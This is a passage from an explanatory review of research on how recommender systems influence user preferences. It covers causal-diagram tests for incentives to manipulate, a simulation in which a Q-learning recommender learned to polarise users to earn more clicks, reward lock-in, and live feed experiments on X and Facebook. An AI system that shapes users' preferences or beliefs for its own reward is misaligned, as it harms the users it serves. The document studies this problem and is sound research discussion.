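where q_m is the film's general appeal, μ_i is how generously the member rates, τ_im is the personal match between the two, and ε_im is the chance effect of mood, company and the evening itself. The match τ_im exists before the member watches the film, and her guess is partly an estimate of it. But the equation assumes this match and does not test for it. Suppose Ruth works out in March what she thinks of a thriller from its director, its plot and her memories of other thrillers. If she uses the same memories and the same reasoning after watching it in May, she will give a similar answer, even if she never had a ready-made opinion of that thriller.

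The guesses also do not contradict the anchoring experiments. Suppose people's ratings would have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars if they saw no predictions, and a site then shows predictions that are too high by one star for half the films, chosen at random, and too low by one star for the rest. With a pull of 0.35 stars in either direction, the correlation between the ratings with and without predictions would be

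1.2 / √(1.2² + 0.35²) = 0.96

People can therefore differ consistently in what they like even if each rating they give is influenced by the rating displayed on the screen. A high correlation is evidence of something stable in the person, but it doesn't show that a recommender has no effect on their ratings.

### Whether the guess shaped the rating

A member who has guessed that she would give a film four stars might later give it four stars to be consistent. Her guess would then act as an anchor, much like a displayed prediction, and would be accurate partly because it influenced her rating.

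If so, the correlation between guesses and ratings should weaken as people forget what they guessed. It was still 0.69 for films rated at least thirty days after the guess. After at least six months it was 0.59, compared with 0.37 for matrix factorisation. MovieLens had shown some members the same film again in another prompt, which could have reminded them of their guess, but leaving out those cases raised the correlation to 0.75.

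The results for ordering films are less reassuring. When at least ninety days had passed, members' guesses ordered only 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for matrix factorisation and 73% for the recommender based on similar films. A fading anchor would produce a decline like this, but only 27 members had enough ratings for this comparison, so chance could also explain much of it.

Chen and colleagues have a stronger test, which uses 238 guesses about films that members said they had not seen but had rated at least a month earlier. Half of those ratings were more than four years old. The guesses could not have changed ratings that already existed, yet the correlation between them was still 0.67. However, the members had probably seen the films and forgotten them, and some remaining memory could have informed their guesses. The trained recommenders did at least as well as the members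 on these films, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.73. The test shows that guesses can match ratings without shaping them, but it does not rule out that guessing shaped ratings in the main sample and contributed to members' advantage over the recommenders there.

Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that asks some members, but not others, for guesses. Asking might raise some ratings and lower others, so the researchers would have to compare members who were asked with members who weren't separately for those likely to guess high and those likely to guess low.

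The sample also leaves out most films that people expected to dislike. Members later rated about 10% of the films they had guessed they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed they would give one star. The members were still ahead after the data were weighted to allow for this, but weighting could not supply reactions to films that nobody watched.

### Shoppers who learn what they want

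*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) considers shoppers who don't know which product features matter to them. In its example, a new hiker asks a shopping agent for boots. The agent is a language model that talks with her and searches the catalogue. She knows her size and budget, but she has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects what ground she can safely walk on. Asking which lug depth she prefers won't help until she knows what it is.

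Their model of such users, called COPREF, represents a user's preferences at turn t of a conversation as a set S_t. It contains the features on which she has formed an opinion, and it starts nearly empty. What the agent has to do to add a feature depends on its type:

- The user can answer a question about a search feature, such as price, straight away.
- She has to see examples before she can form an opinion on an experience feature, such as a neckline.
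- She needs an explanation before she can form an opinion on a credence feature, such as one fabric rather than another.

To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned each about ten features. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that had the same type for everyone.

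The COSHOP benchmark uses 300 simulated shoppers based on real people's records of buying clothes or rating films and books. Each shopper's hidden target is the last item the real person bought or rated highly. An agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. Another language model plays the shopper and picks one of the five, using only the opinions the shopper has formed by then. The agent succeeds if the pick is the target.

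| Agent | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Poor searching explains little of this for the stronger agents. When claude-sonnet-4.6 received the shopper's full preferences at the start, it found the target 94% of the time on average. The main problem was that shoppers learned too little. In all three domains, whichever agent they used, they ended up with opinions on at most 54% of the relevant features on average. The agents asked many questions and showed examples but typically gave no explanations, so the shoppers formed no opinions on credence features. Replacing the agents' item descriptions with complete ones raised gpt-4.1-mini's average success rate from 36% to 46%.

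These figures depend on simulated shoppers and on a language model that correctly identified which features an agent was asking about only 74% of the time. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

Saracay and colleagues say that users construct their preferences, and cite the psychological research on construction, but their model is closer to Plott's account. The hidden target fixes what the shopper will want on every feature before the conversation starts. If the target includes deep lugs, she will want them as soon as she understands what they are, no matter which agent explains them or how. An agent can influence which features she has opinions about by the end, but not what those opinions are. The model also assumes that she never revises or forgets an opinion. In this model, an agent that talked her into the most expensive tread would have no effect on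 her preferences.

The study of sweater shoppers doesn't settle the matter either, because it counted any stated preference as a success. A person who has just seen some necklines and is asked the same question again may name one to be helpful. The researchers could have shown different examples to two randomly assigned groups. If the groups then favoured different necklines, the examples would have shaped the answers rather than only revealing existing tastes.

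### A change without a starting point

The simplest way to define a preference shift is to subtract a user's initial preference from her later one, u_t − u_0. If Ruth had no preference about podcasts at the start, u_0 does not exist. The method of Carroll and colleagues, which penalises a recommender for moving users away from their initial preferences, will still estimate one for her. Its network always outputs a distribution over possible preferences, and having no preference is not among the options.

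One reply is that influence never needed a starting point. The general definition compares the distribution of a user's preferences under policy A with the distribution under policy B at the same date, and u_0 appears nowhere in it. Suppose that after six months under A, 40% of readers prefer long podcasts, 40% prefer short ones and 20% have no preference. Under B, the figures are 10%, 10% and 80%. The total variation distance is

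½ (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6) = 0.6

so A has a large influence relative to B, even if no reader had any preference about podcasts when the six months began.

The result depends on treating "no preference" as an outcome. An analyst who left out everyone without a preference would find an even split between long and short under both policies, and therefore no influence. A survey that forced everyone to choose could produce the same even split if people without a preference picked at random. Using Wasserstein distance would also require deciding how far having no preference is from preferring long podcasts. Having no preference isn't a midpoint between preferring long and preferring short podcasts, as indifference might be.

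A larger problem is that the comparison is symmetrical. It shows that A and B produce readers with different preferences, but not that either policy preserved or distorted what readers wanted. A designer who wants to limit influence can still limit the distance from a baseline policy, but has to defend that limit on the merits of the baseline, and can no longer defend it as protecting preferences readers already had.

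Readers' satisfaction also cannot settle which policy is better if A and B each lead people to enjoy what that policy recommends, because each then does well by the preferences it helped to create. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the usual justification for recommenders, that they estimate what users prefer and then supply it, lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. That gap is harder to ignore when preferences are constructed, because the system may have helped to form the preference it is supposed to satisfy.

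Another reply gives up the idea of a single inner ranking and describes a person by how she would respond to many ways of asking. For each way of asking q, let R_q be her response and w_q the weight the analyst gives it, with the weights adding up to 1. The influence of A relative to B is then

I = Σ_q w_q d( P(R_q | do(A)), P(R_q | do(B)) )

This definition allows for the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, because it does not require the answers to agree. The table shows the share of readers who favour long podcasts in three tests.

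| Way of asking | Under B | Under A |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one to hear now | 50% | 65% |
| Name a price for each | 50% | 40% |
| Say which is better | 50% | 50% |

With equal weights and total variation, the influence is (0.15 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.08. An analyst who used only the choice test would report 0.15, and one who asked only which is better would report zero. The result therefore depends partly on the choice of questions and weights.

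Answering one question can also change a reader's answers to the others. A reader who has just named a price may then choose differently, so researchers would have to put each question to a separate random group. They would learn how the population responds to each way of asking, but not how any one reader would respond to all of them.

The new definition weakens the separation between preferences and behaviour most, because it measures differences in what people would do under various conditions, and answering a question is itself an action. Those differences could come from people's beliefs about podcasts, their tastes or their methods of answering. If the results of all three tests moved towards long podcasts, a researcher could reasonably say that A had made readers prefer them, whichever account of preferences is right. In the table, readers choose long podcasts more often under A but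 are less likely to price them higher, so a researcher can report both differences but cannot say which way readers' preferences moved.

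## Influence, the incentive to influence, and manipulation

Suppose a trial shows that Ruth's app has made its users prefer long podcasts. This result doesn't show that the app stood to gain from the change or that it manipulated its users, because the trial measured only what they prefer, not why or how the app changed their preferences.

### Three claims that can come apart

A recommender can influence a user without having an incentive to do so. For example, an app that recommends stories at random may show a user one about archaeology and give her a lasting interest in the subject. Random selection has no objective that changing her interests could advance, and nobody has deceived or pressured her.

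A system can also have an incentive to influence users without influencing them. Suppose a long-horizon ranker would get more clicks over a year if it first turned Ruth into a follower of crime news. Its training logs contain few slates full of crime news, so it never learns this, and her interest in crime news doesn't change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists limited data, too little training and too simple a model among the reasons a system may not act on an incentive.

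Manipulation always involves influence, but it can happen without the system having an incentive to influence. For example, an editor who dislikes a candidate for mayor could secretly pin misleading stories about her to the top of every slate. Almost any definition would count the resulting change in readers' opinions as manipulation. But the ranker's objective is clicks, so if the pinned stories get fewer clicks than the ones they replace, pinning them lowers its score.

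### The incentive as a path in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for incentives using causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has a decision node for what the system chooses, a utility node for what it is trained to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into the decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses. For a news app, the diagram contains these arrows:

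- original opinions → the app's model of her opinions → slate
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- slate → influenced opinions → clicks
- slate → clicks

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. Ruth's influenced opinions lie on such a path, because the slate affects her opinions and her opinions affect her clicks. The slate cannot affect her original opinions, which she held before seeing it, so they are not on such a path, even though the app would do better if she had always been easy to please.

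The path shows that an incentive is possible, but whether there is one depends on the numbers. Suppose the app can show Ruth a calm slate, which leaves her unworried about crime, or an alarming one, which worries her. The table gives her expected clicks for each combination of slate and mood.

| Slate | Ruth unworried | Ruth worried |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6 | 4 |
| Alarming | 5 | 9 |

The calm slate earns 6 clicks and the alarming one earns 9, so the app chooses the alarming slate. To test for an incentive, keep that slate but give Ruth the mood she would have had after the calm one. She then clicks only 5 times. The formal condition is that, for every optimal policy,

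E[ U_{X_d} | pa ] ≠ E[ U | pa ]

Here U is the number of clicks, X is Ruth's mood, and pa is the information available to the app when it chooses a slate. X_d is the mood she would have had after some other slate d, and U_{X_d} is the number of clicks the app's chosen slate would get if she were in that mood. In the example, the two click counts differ (5 ≠ 9), so the app has an incentive to affect her mood.

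Suppose the alarming slate would earn 9 clicks regardless of Ruth's mood. The app would still choose it, and she would still end up worried, but both sides of the formula would equal 9. Her worry would be a side effect, which the definition deliberately excludes. An app with no incentive to worry its readers can therefore worry them just as much as an app that has one.

The condition also holds in some cases where the app loses by changing the user. If the alarming slate earned 8 clicks from an unworried Ruth and 7 from a worried one, it would still beat the calm slate's 6. The two sides of the condition would differ, even though her worry loses the app a click. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, handle this by speaking of an instrumental goal only if the influence also raises the expected reward. Another limit, which Everitt and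 colleagues acknowledge, is that the diagram alone does not show how strong an incentive is.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by changing the reward. A separate model predicts how often Ruth would click on a slate given her original opinions, and the app is rewarded for those predicted clicks instead of her real ones. Her influenced opinions no longer affect the reward, so the path is broken. The model predicts 5 clicks for the alarming slate and 6 for the calm one, so the app chooses the calm slate. The app still tries to find stories she would like, and these may change her opinions, but the change doesn't increase its reward.

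The model must predict the clicks of the user as they were before earlier posts affected them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt also co-wrote, shows that if engineers train the model on ordinary logs instead, the app still chooses the alarming slate, even though the diagram has no path through Ruth's opinions. The logs include readers who saw alarming slates, became worried and then clicked 9 times, so the model predicts 9 clicks for the alarming slate.

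To detect this, Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" for each variable, meaning the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. One can then ask what would happen if a mechanism changed and the system had a chance to adapt. Suppose alarming stories stopped worrying people. New logs would show 5 clicks for the alarming slate, a model trained on them would predict 5, and the retrained app would switch to the calm slate. In their notation, the dependence is

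H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃

where H̃₂ is the rule by which people's opinions respond to content, Ũ is the rule that predicts clicks, and D̃ is the app's policy. The policy adapts to how people are influenced, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign that the system influences them in a goal-directed way. If the click model came from a source that did not depend on people's reactions, the first arrow would be missing. The original diagram looks the same in both cases.

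Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if no mechanism other than the system's own policy depends on another mechanism. They add that Everitt and colleagues probably intended a different way of obtaining the model, so the objection is more to the diagram's ambiguity than to the proposal. Still, Kenton and colleagues describe training on past user data as common practice, so an engineer who followed only the diagram could easily build the version that keeps the incentive.

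Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a practical problem that remains even if the model is right at the start. If Ruth becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the app, an app that is rewarded for the clicks her old opinions predict will rarely show her political content. Updating the model from her recent clicks would solve this, but those clicks also reflect the app's influence on her.

### Path-specific objectives

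Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a related method, path-specific objectives, in 2022. Designers name the "delicate state", the parts of a person that the system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods. They also specify a "natural distribution" for the delicate state, and the system evaluates its choices as if its actions could not alter that distribution. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes the method as preventing the algorithm from using elements on the causal path to preference change as a means to an end.

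If Ruth's mood is the delicate state and she would naturally be unworried, the alarming slate counts for 5 clicks and the calm one for 6, so the app chooses the calm slate. But if she would naturally be worried half the time, the alarming slate counts for (5 + 9) / 2 = 7 clicks and the calm one for (6 + 4) / 2 = 5. The app then chooses the alarming slate and makes her worried all the time, although its objective does not reward it for doing so.

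Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to influence people and hiding it. A system has no such incentive if its actions cannot affect people, and a heavy enough penalty on influence may also remove it. Hiding the incentive means training the system with a deliberately wrong causal model, in which its choices do not affect parts of the user's state. Designers still have to decide which parts of the user's state count as delicate and what the user would naturally be like, and the second decision is no more neutral than the choice of a baseline.

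### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn on its own to increase its reward by changing users, which they call "user tampering". Their causal influence diagram includes a user's hidden opinions as well as the clicks the system records, because the same clicks can come from different opinions.

In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and 0.1 for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrist users' click probabilities stay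 the same. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

A small calculation shows why polarising a user can pay. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 10%. Showing her only left-wing posts would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If the recommender starts with seven right-wing posts, her probability reaches the limit, and the expected total is

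7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 ≈ 18

The recommender used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. It trained on five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right. With left-wing users, it mostly spent the first quarter of the session learning their preferences and the second quarter showing them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not change, it followed their initial preferences. It used the same strategy with kinds of user it had not trained on.

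Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarising effect in their simulation. They based it on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but greatly simplified it. The result shows that a learning system can find and use such an effect if one exists, but not that real feeds polarise people or that a larger system with less complete training would discover the strategy.

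Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a crude rule that chose posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best click rate so far. The crude rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because the recommender kept converging on the polarising strategy when a less harmful one would have done about as well. However, ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the crude rule also benefits from polarising users by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the recommender gained by polarising them systematically.

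Their formal definition covers more than this strategy. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make from the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. A news app that avoids showing a third thunderstorm story because readers tire of the subject would meet this definition, though few readers would object.

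### What writers add to influence to get manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues find four elements in existing accounts of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each of them runs into difficult cases.

An incentive to influence people isn't enough to make a system manipulative. A tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn as much as possible has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful. Nor is an incentive necessary, since a system with random settings could, with very low probability, behave in a highly manipulative way. Carroll, Chan and colleagues nevertheless expect much of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn to come from incentives in training, which designers can look for before launch. Training a system on a short horizon, such as the next click, gives only partial protection, because engineers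 who repeatedly adjust the system and keep whichever version is most profitable may end up selecting for long-term influence that no version was trained to exert.

The concept of intent is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss a more precise definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to be better, given its goals and its model of the world. This definition is hard to apply to a recommender because its model of the world is often hard to extract from its millions of parameters.

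Suppose engineers test 100 versions of a ranker and keep the one with the most reading time after three months. That version works by making readers anxious, which nobody planned or noticed. The chosen ranker is fixed, so it would not change if anxious readers started to read less. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, it is therefore not an agent by itself. The ranker and the process that selected it do form an agent together, because the engineers would have kept a different version if readers had reacted differently. On this view, any intent belongs to the whole system, including the company. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires less of a human manipulator, who need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how. That description could fit the company, and applying it would not require interpreting the ranker.

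Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not assent.

A feed that is fully disclosed but almost impossible to resist doesn't fit this scheme well. Suppose Ruth's app discloses at the top of every slate that it is designed to keep her reading by ending each story with an unanswered question. She understands this and wants to stop at eleven, but is still reading at two. The influence isn't covert, so it isn't manipulation on this account. If she doesn't assent, it should count as coercion. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues also describe coercion as leaving a person with only one acceptable option, which she then rationally takes.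 Ruth could close the app without penalty, but she can't bring herself to act on her decision to stop. Ashton and Franklin avoid the difficulty by denying that manipulation has to be hidden.

A recent experiment suggests that noticing influence does not prevent it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug-company shares, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. When it framed its arguments around a participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% of participants reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not, although the evidence and the recommendation were the same. Participants noticed the personalisation and said they felt more influenced. However, the experiment used a conversation rather than a recommendation feed, and noticing personalisation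 is different from understanding how it works. The result also does not show manipulation, because several rankings were reasonable and participants may simply have found the personalised arguments more relevant.

Covertness is also hard to measure. Users can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. Nearly every recommender is covert if covertness means that users don't understand how the algorithm makes its decisions, but few are if it means that users don't know there is an algorithm.

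Some hidden influence helps people, which is a problem for definitions of manipulation that require harm. Suppose an app infers that Omar is recovering from a gambling addiction and quietly removes betting stories from his recommendations. He gambles less and never finds out why. If manipulation requires harm, this probably isn't manipulation. Someone who thinks it wrong to bypass Omar's judgement may reply that doing so is itself a harm, but then all covert influence is harmful, and requiring harm adds nothing to requiring covertness.

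Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This definition again compares two potential outcomes, so it requires a baseline. It also requires a standard for "better off", which is hard to supply if the action has changed what the person values.

### Five groups of objections

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues do not try to settle what manipulation is. Their SHAPE framework gathers common objections to influence into five overlapping groups, whose initials form its name:

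- **Secrecy.** A user may not know that someone intends to influence her, or may know this but not how. Ruth may know that her feed aims to keep her reading without knowing that it does so with stories increasingly sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. Secrecy is not always wrong, however. A physiotherapy robot may help a stroke patient by hiding how far the patient has really progressed.
- **Harm.** Influence may make someone worse off. This doesn't settle whether it is wrong either, since a surgeon also causes pain.
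- **Agency.** Influence may remove options, attach costs or rewards to them, happen without consent, bypass reason or be hard to resist. The disclosed feed that keeps Ruth up until two belongs here. But people also give up some control willingly, for example by following a set course of study.
- **Privacy.** Influence may depend on information that a person did not agree to share for that purpose, or on mass surveillance. If an app infers from Ruth's reading that she is depressed and shows her articles that help, she may be better off and still have good reason to object.
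- **Exogeneity.** Influence may put other people's interests ahead of the user's, or give one group power over another. Suppose an app promotes a travel guide that pays it a commission over one that would suit Ruth better. She may still have a better holiday than she would with no guide at all, so whether she has been harmed depends on the comparison, but the app has put its own interests first.

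The framework can describe cases that the four-part account handles poorly, because it allows influence to be objectionable without being manipulative. It gives no rule for weighing objections against each other, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say that where to draw the line will depend on the context.

Several of these objections concern how a change came about, which a distance between two distributions does not measure. A forged council memo and a genuine one could equally raise readers' confidence that the library will close. The measured influence would be the same, but only the forgery involves deception.

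### Changes that a user would welcome

Ashton and Franklin argue that the technical remedies also do not account for users who want to change. Rewarding predicted clicks, penalising preference shifts and blocking causal paths all aim to limit the system's part in changing a user.

Suppose the same slates give Ruth and Omar the same new interest in cycling, and the app gains the same number of clicks from each. Ruth has been trying to get fit and welcomes the new interest. Omar thinks he already spends too much time on hobbies and wishes it would go away. The causal diagram and every number in it are the same for both. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without knowledge of meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences.

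Adding a node to the diagram for what the user wants to want wouldn't solve this problem, because the engineers would need to know the node's value. They can't learn it from clicks, since Ruth and Omar click alike.

Ashton and Franklin distinguish several questions that one could ask a user about her preferences. One is whether she dislikes a taste she has now, as with a guilty pleasure. Another is which tastes she would like to have in the future. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A third is whether she cares how her preferences change. She might welcome an interest in cycling but object to acquiring it from an app that had hidden everything else.

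They propose that a recommender which could predict how an item would change someone should ask for her consent first. Film classification similarly warns viewers about content beforehand. A recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that someone loves 1970s musicals, she could say whether she recognises that taste or considers it an anomaly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking later whether they approve of a change that has happened. They point out that a platform may not want to act on the answers, and that it may be wrong to satisfy some meta-preferences.

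Ashton and Franklin admit that this would not end manipulation, because a recommender could change users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their approval. They consider meta-preferences more stable, though experiences such as a chronic illness can alter them, and they leave open how easily a recommender could do so. If the app earns a reward whenever Ruth approves of a change, a causal influence diagram shows this danger as a path from the slate through her meta-preferences to her approval and then to the reward. Using only the wishes she expressed before she joined would break this path, but it would also bind her to those wishes after she had changed her mind for good reasons.

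### By whose preferences to judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning problems use a single reward function to assign a value to each action. In their version, the reward function R_θ depends on a person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

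Their example is a man called Bob. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, and the believer values it at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to both, the totals over ten steps are as follows.

| Preferences used to judge | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
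|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 0 |
| The natural Bob's throughout | −1,000 | 0 |
| The believer's throughout | 1,000 | 0 |

The first row is the sum Σ R_{θ_t}, which evaluates each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. He dislikes the first item and enjoys the other nine. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this sum, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Such a system would convert Bob whenever it planned more than two steps ahead. Planning only one step ahead would prevent this, but they show that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

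Judging every step by the initial preferences, Σ R_{θ_0}, protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one forever. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may then keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would eventually have questioned them himself.

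Most people will side with the natural Bob, but the numbers in the table don't justify this choice. Suppose instead that Bob is a boy who hates reading, and the system can give him books that make him love it. Every number in the table could stay the same, but many people would now side with the later Bob. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective.

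Sometimes a person would be dissatisfied whether or not the system influenced them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. He would come to hate the life if it did, and would go on wanting it if it didn't. Either way, he would wish the assistant had done the opposite, unlike Bob, who is content with whatever the system does to him.

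Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that each objective either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that a system following it would do nothing in many settings. They remain hopeful that AI systems can make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count. A cautious objective is especially hard to apply to a recommender because a recommender always has to show something, so its designers would first have to decide which slate counts as doing nothing.

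## What experiments on live platforms measure

An experiment on a live feed compares two recommendation policies, because the comparison group must also be shown something. Each result describes the difference between those two policies for one outcome over one period. Some findings that look contradictory compare different pairs of policies or involve users with different histories.

### One pair of feeds, two histories

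In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active American users to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without X's cooperation. 4,965 people completed the study, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main results compare all participants by assigned feed, including those who didn't keep to it.

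Some participants already used the chronological feed, so the trial contained two experiments. Among the 1,206 who did, switching to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations compared with staying on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). An index of attitudes to policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21).

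About 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 25% of those who switched. The influence on that opinion, measured by total variation, was 0.055.

The other 3,759 participants started on the algorithmic feed. Moving them to the chronological one had no detectable effect on their attitudes. This is puzzling if influence depends only on the two policies, since the distance from A to B should equal the distance from B to A. But the two groups had different histories. If h is what a user has seen and done before the trial, each experiment measures

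I_t(A, B | h) = d( P(Z_t | h, do(A)), P(Z_t | h, do(B)) )

and h differs between people who are new to the algorithm and people who have used it for years.

Past exposure to an algorithm can affect what people see later, partly through the accounts they follow. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues also found that, on the chronological feed after the trial, users who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would see 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those who had stayed. When someone turns the algorithm off, her chronological feed still includes accounts that the algorithm led her to follow, much as in Lum and Lazovich's simulation.

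Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to the same content. On average, they were older and more educated, and used X more for hard news. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the difference between the two experiments, but the researchers couldn't measure every relevant trait, such as a desire for control. The trial therefore measured the algorithm's effect on people who had avoided it, and is weaker evidence of its effect on the other 76% when they first used it.

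During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also switched off the platforms' feed algorithms for an experiment, replacing participants' usual feeds with chronological ones. In 2023 they reported no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes, although the political content in the feeds changed substantially and participants engaged less with the platforms. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this may be because first exposure to the algorithm has a lasting effect, which would not show up when people later left it.

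Experiments that compared using a platform with not using it gave different results. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivating it during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though that effect missed the significance threshold set in advance.

### Changing one ingredient

An algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways. On X, the algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often, and the average post it showed had almost five times as many likes. If some of these differences make people more hostile to the other political party and others make them less hostile, their effects may cancel out.

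*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that changed only the amount of hostile political content in people's feeds. A browser extension reranked X's algorithmic feed while people used it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, which saw X's normal ranking.

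The study ran in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven days of treatment, and 1,256 people completed it. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second. The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On average, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). In each experiment, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' ratings is at least as large as the difference between their averages.

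Piccardi and colleagues compare the first effect with about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. By the same conversion, the confidence interval runs from under three months to nearly six years. They published the final version in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). An outside researcher told Science Media Centre Spain that the size of the effect should not be overgeneralised, because the study took place during a heated election season among people whose feeds already contained a lot of politics.

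Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm had no detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and hostility between parties. This is compatible with the extension trial's result, because a chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts. Switching to it may not reduce exposure to them much, whereas the extension cut that exposure by nine-tenths. The trials also took place a year apart, and only the later one was in an election year.

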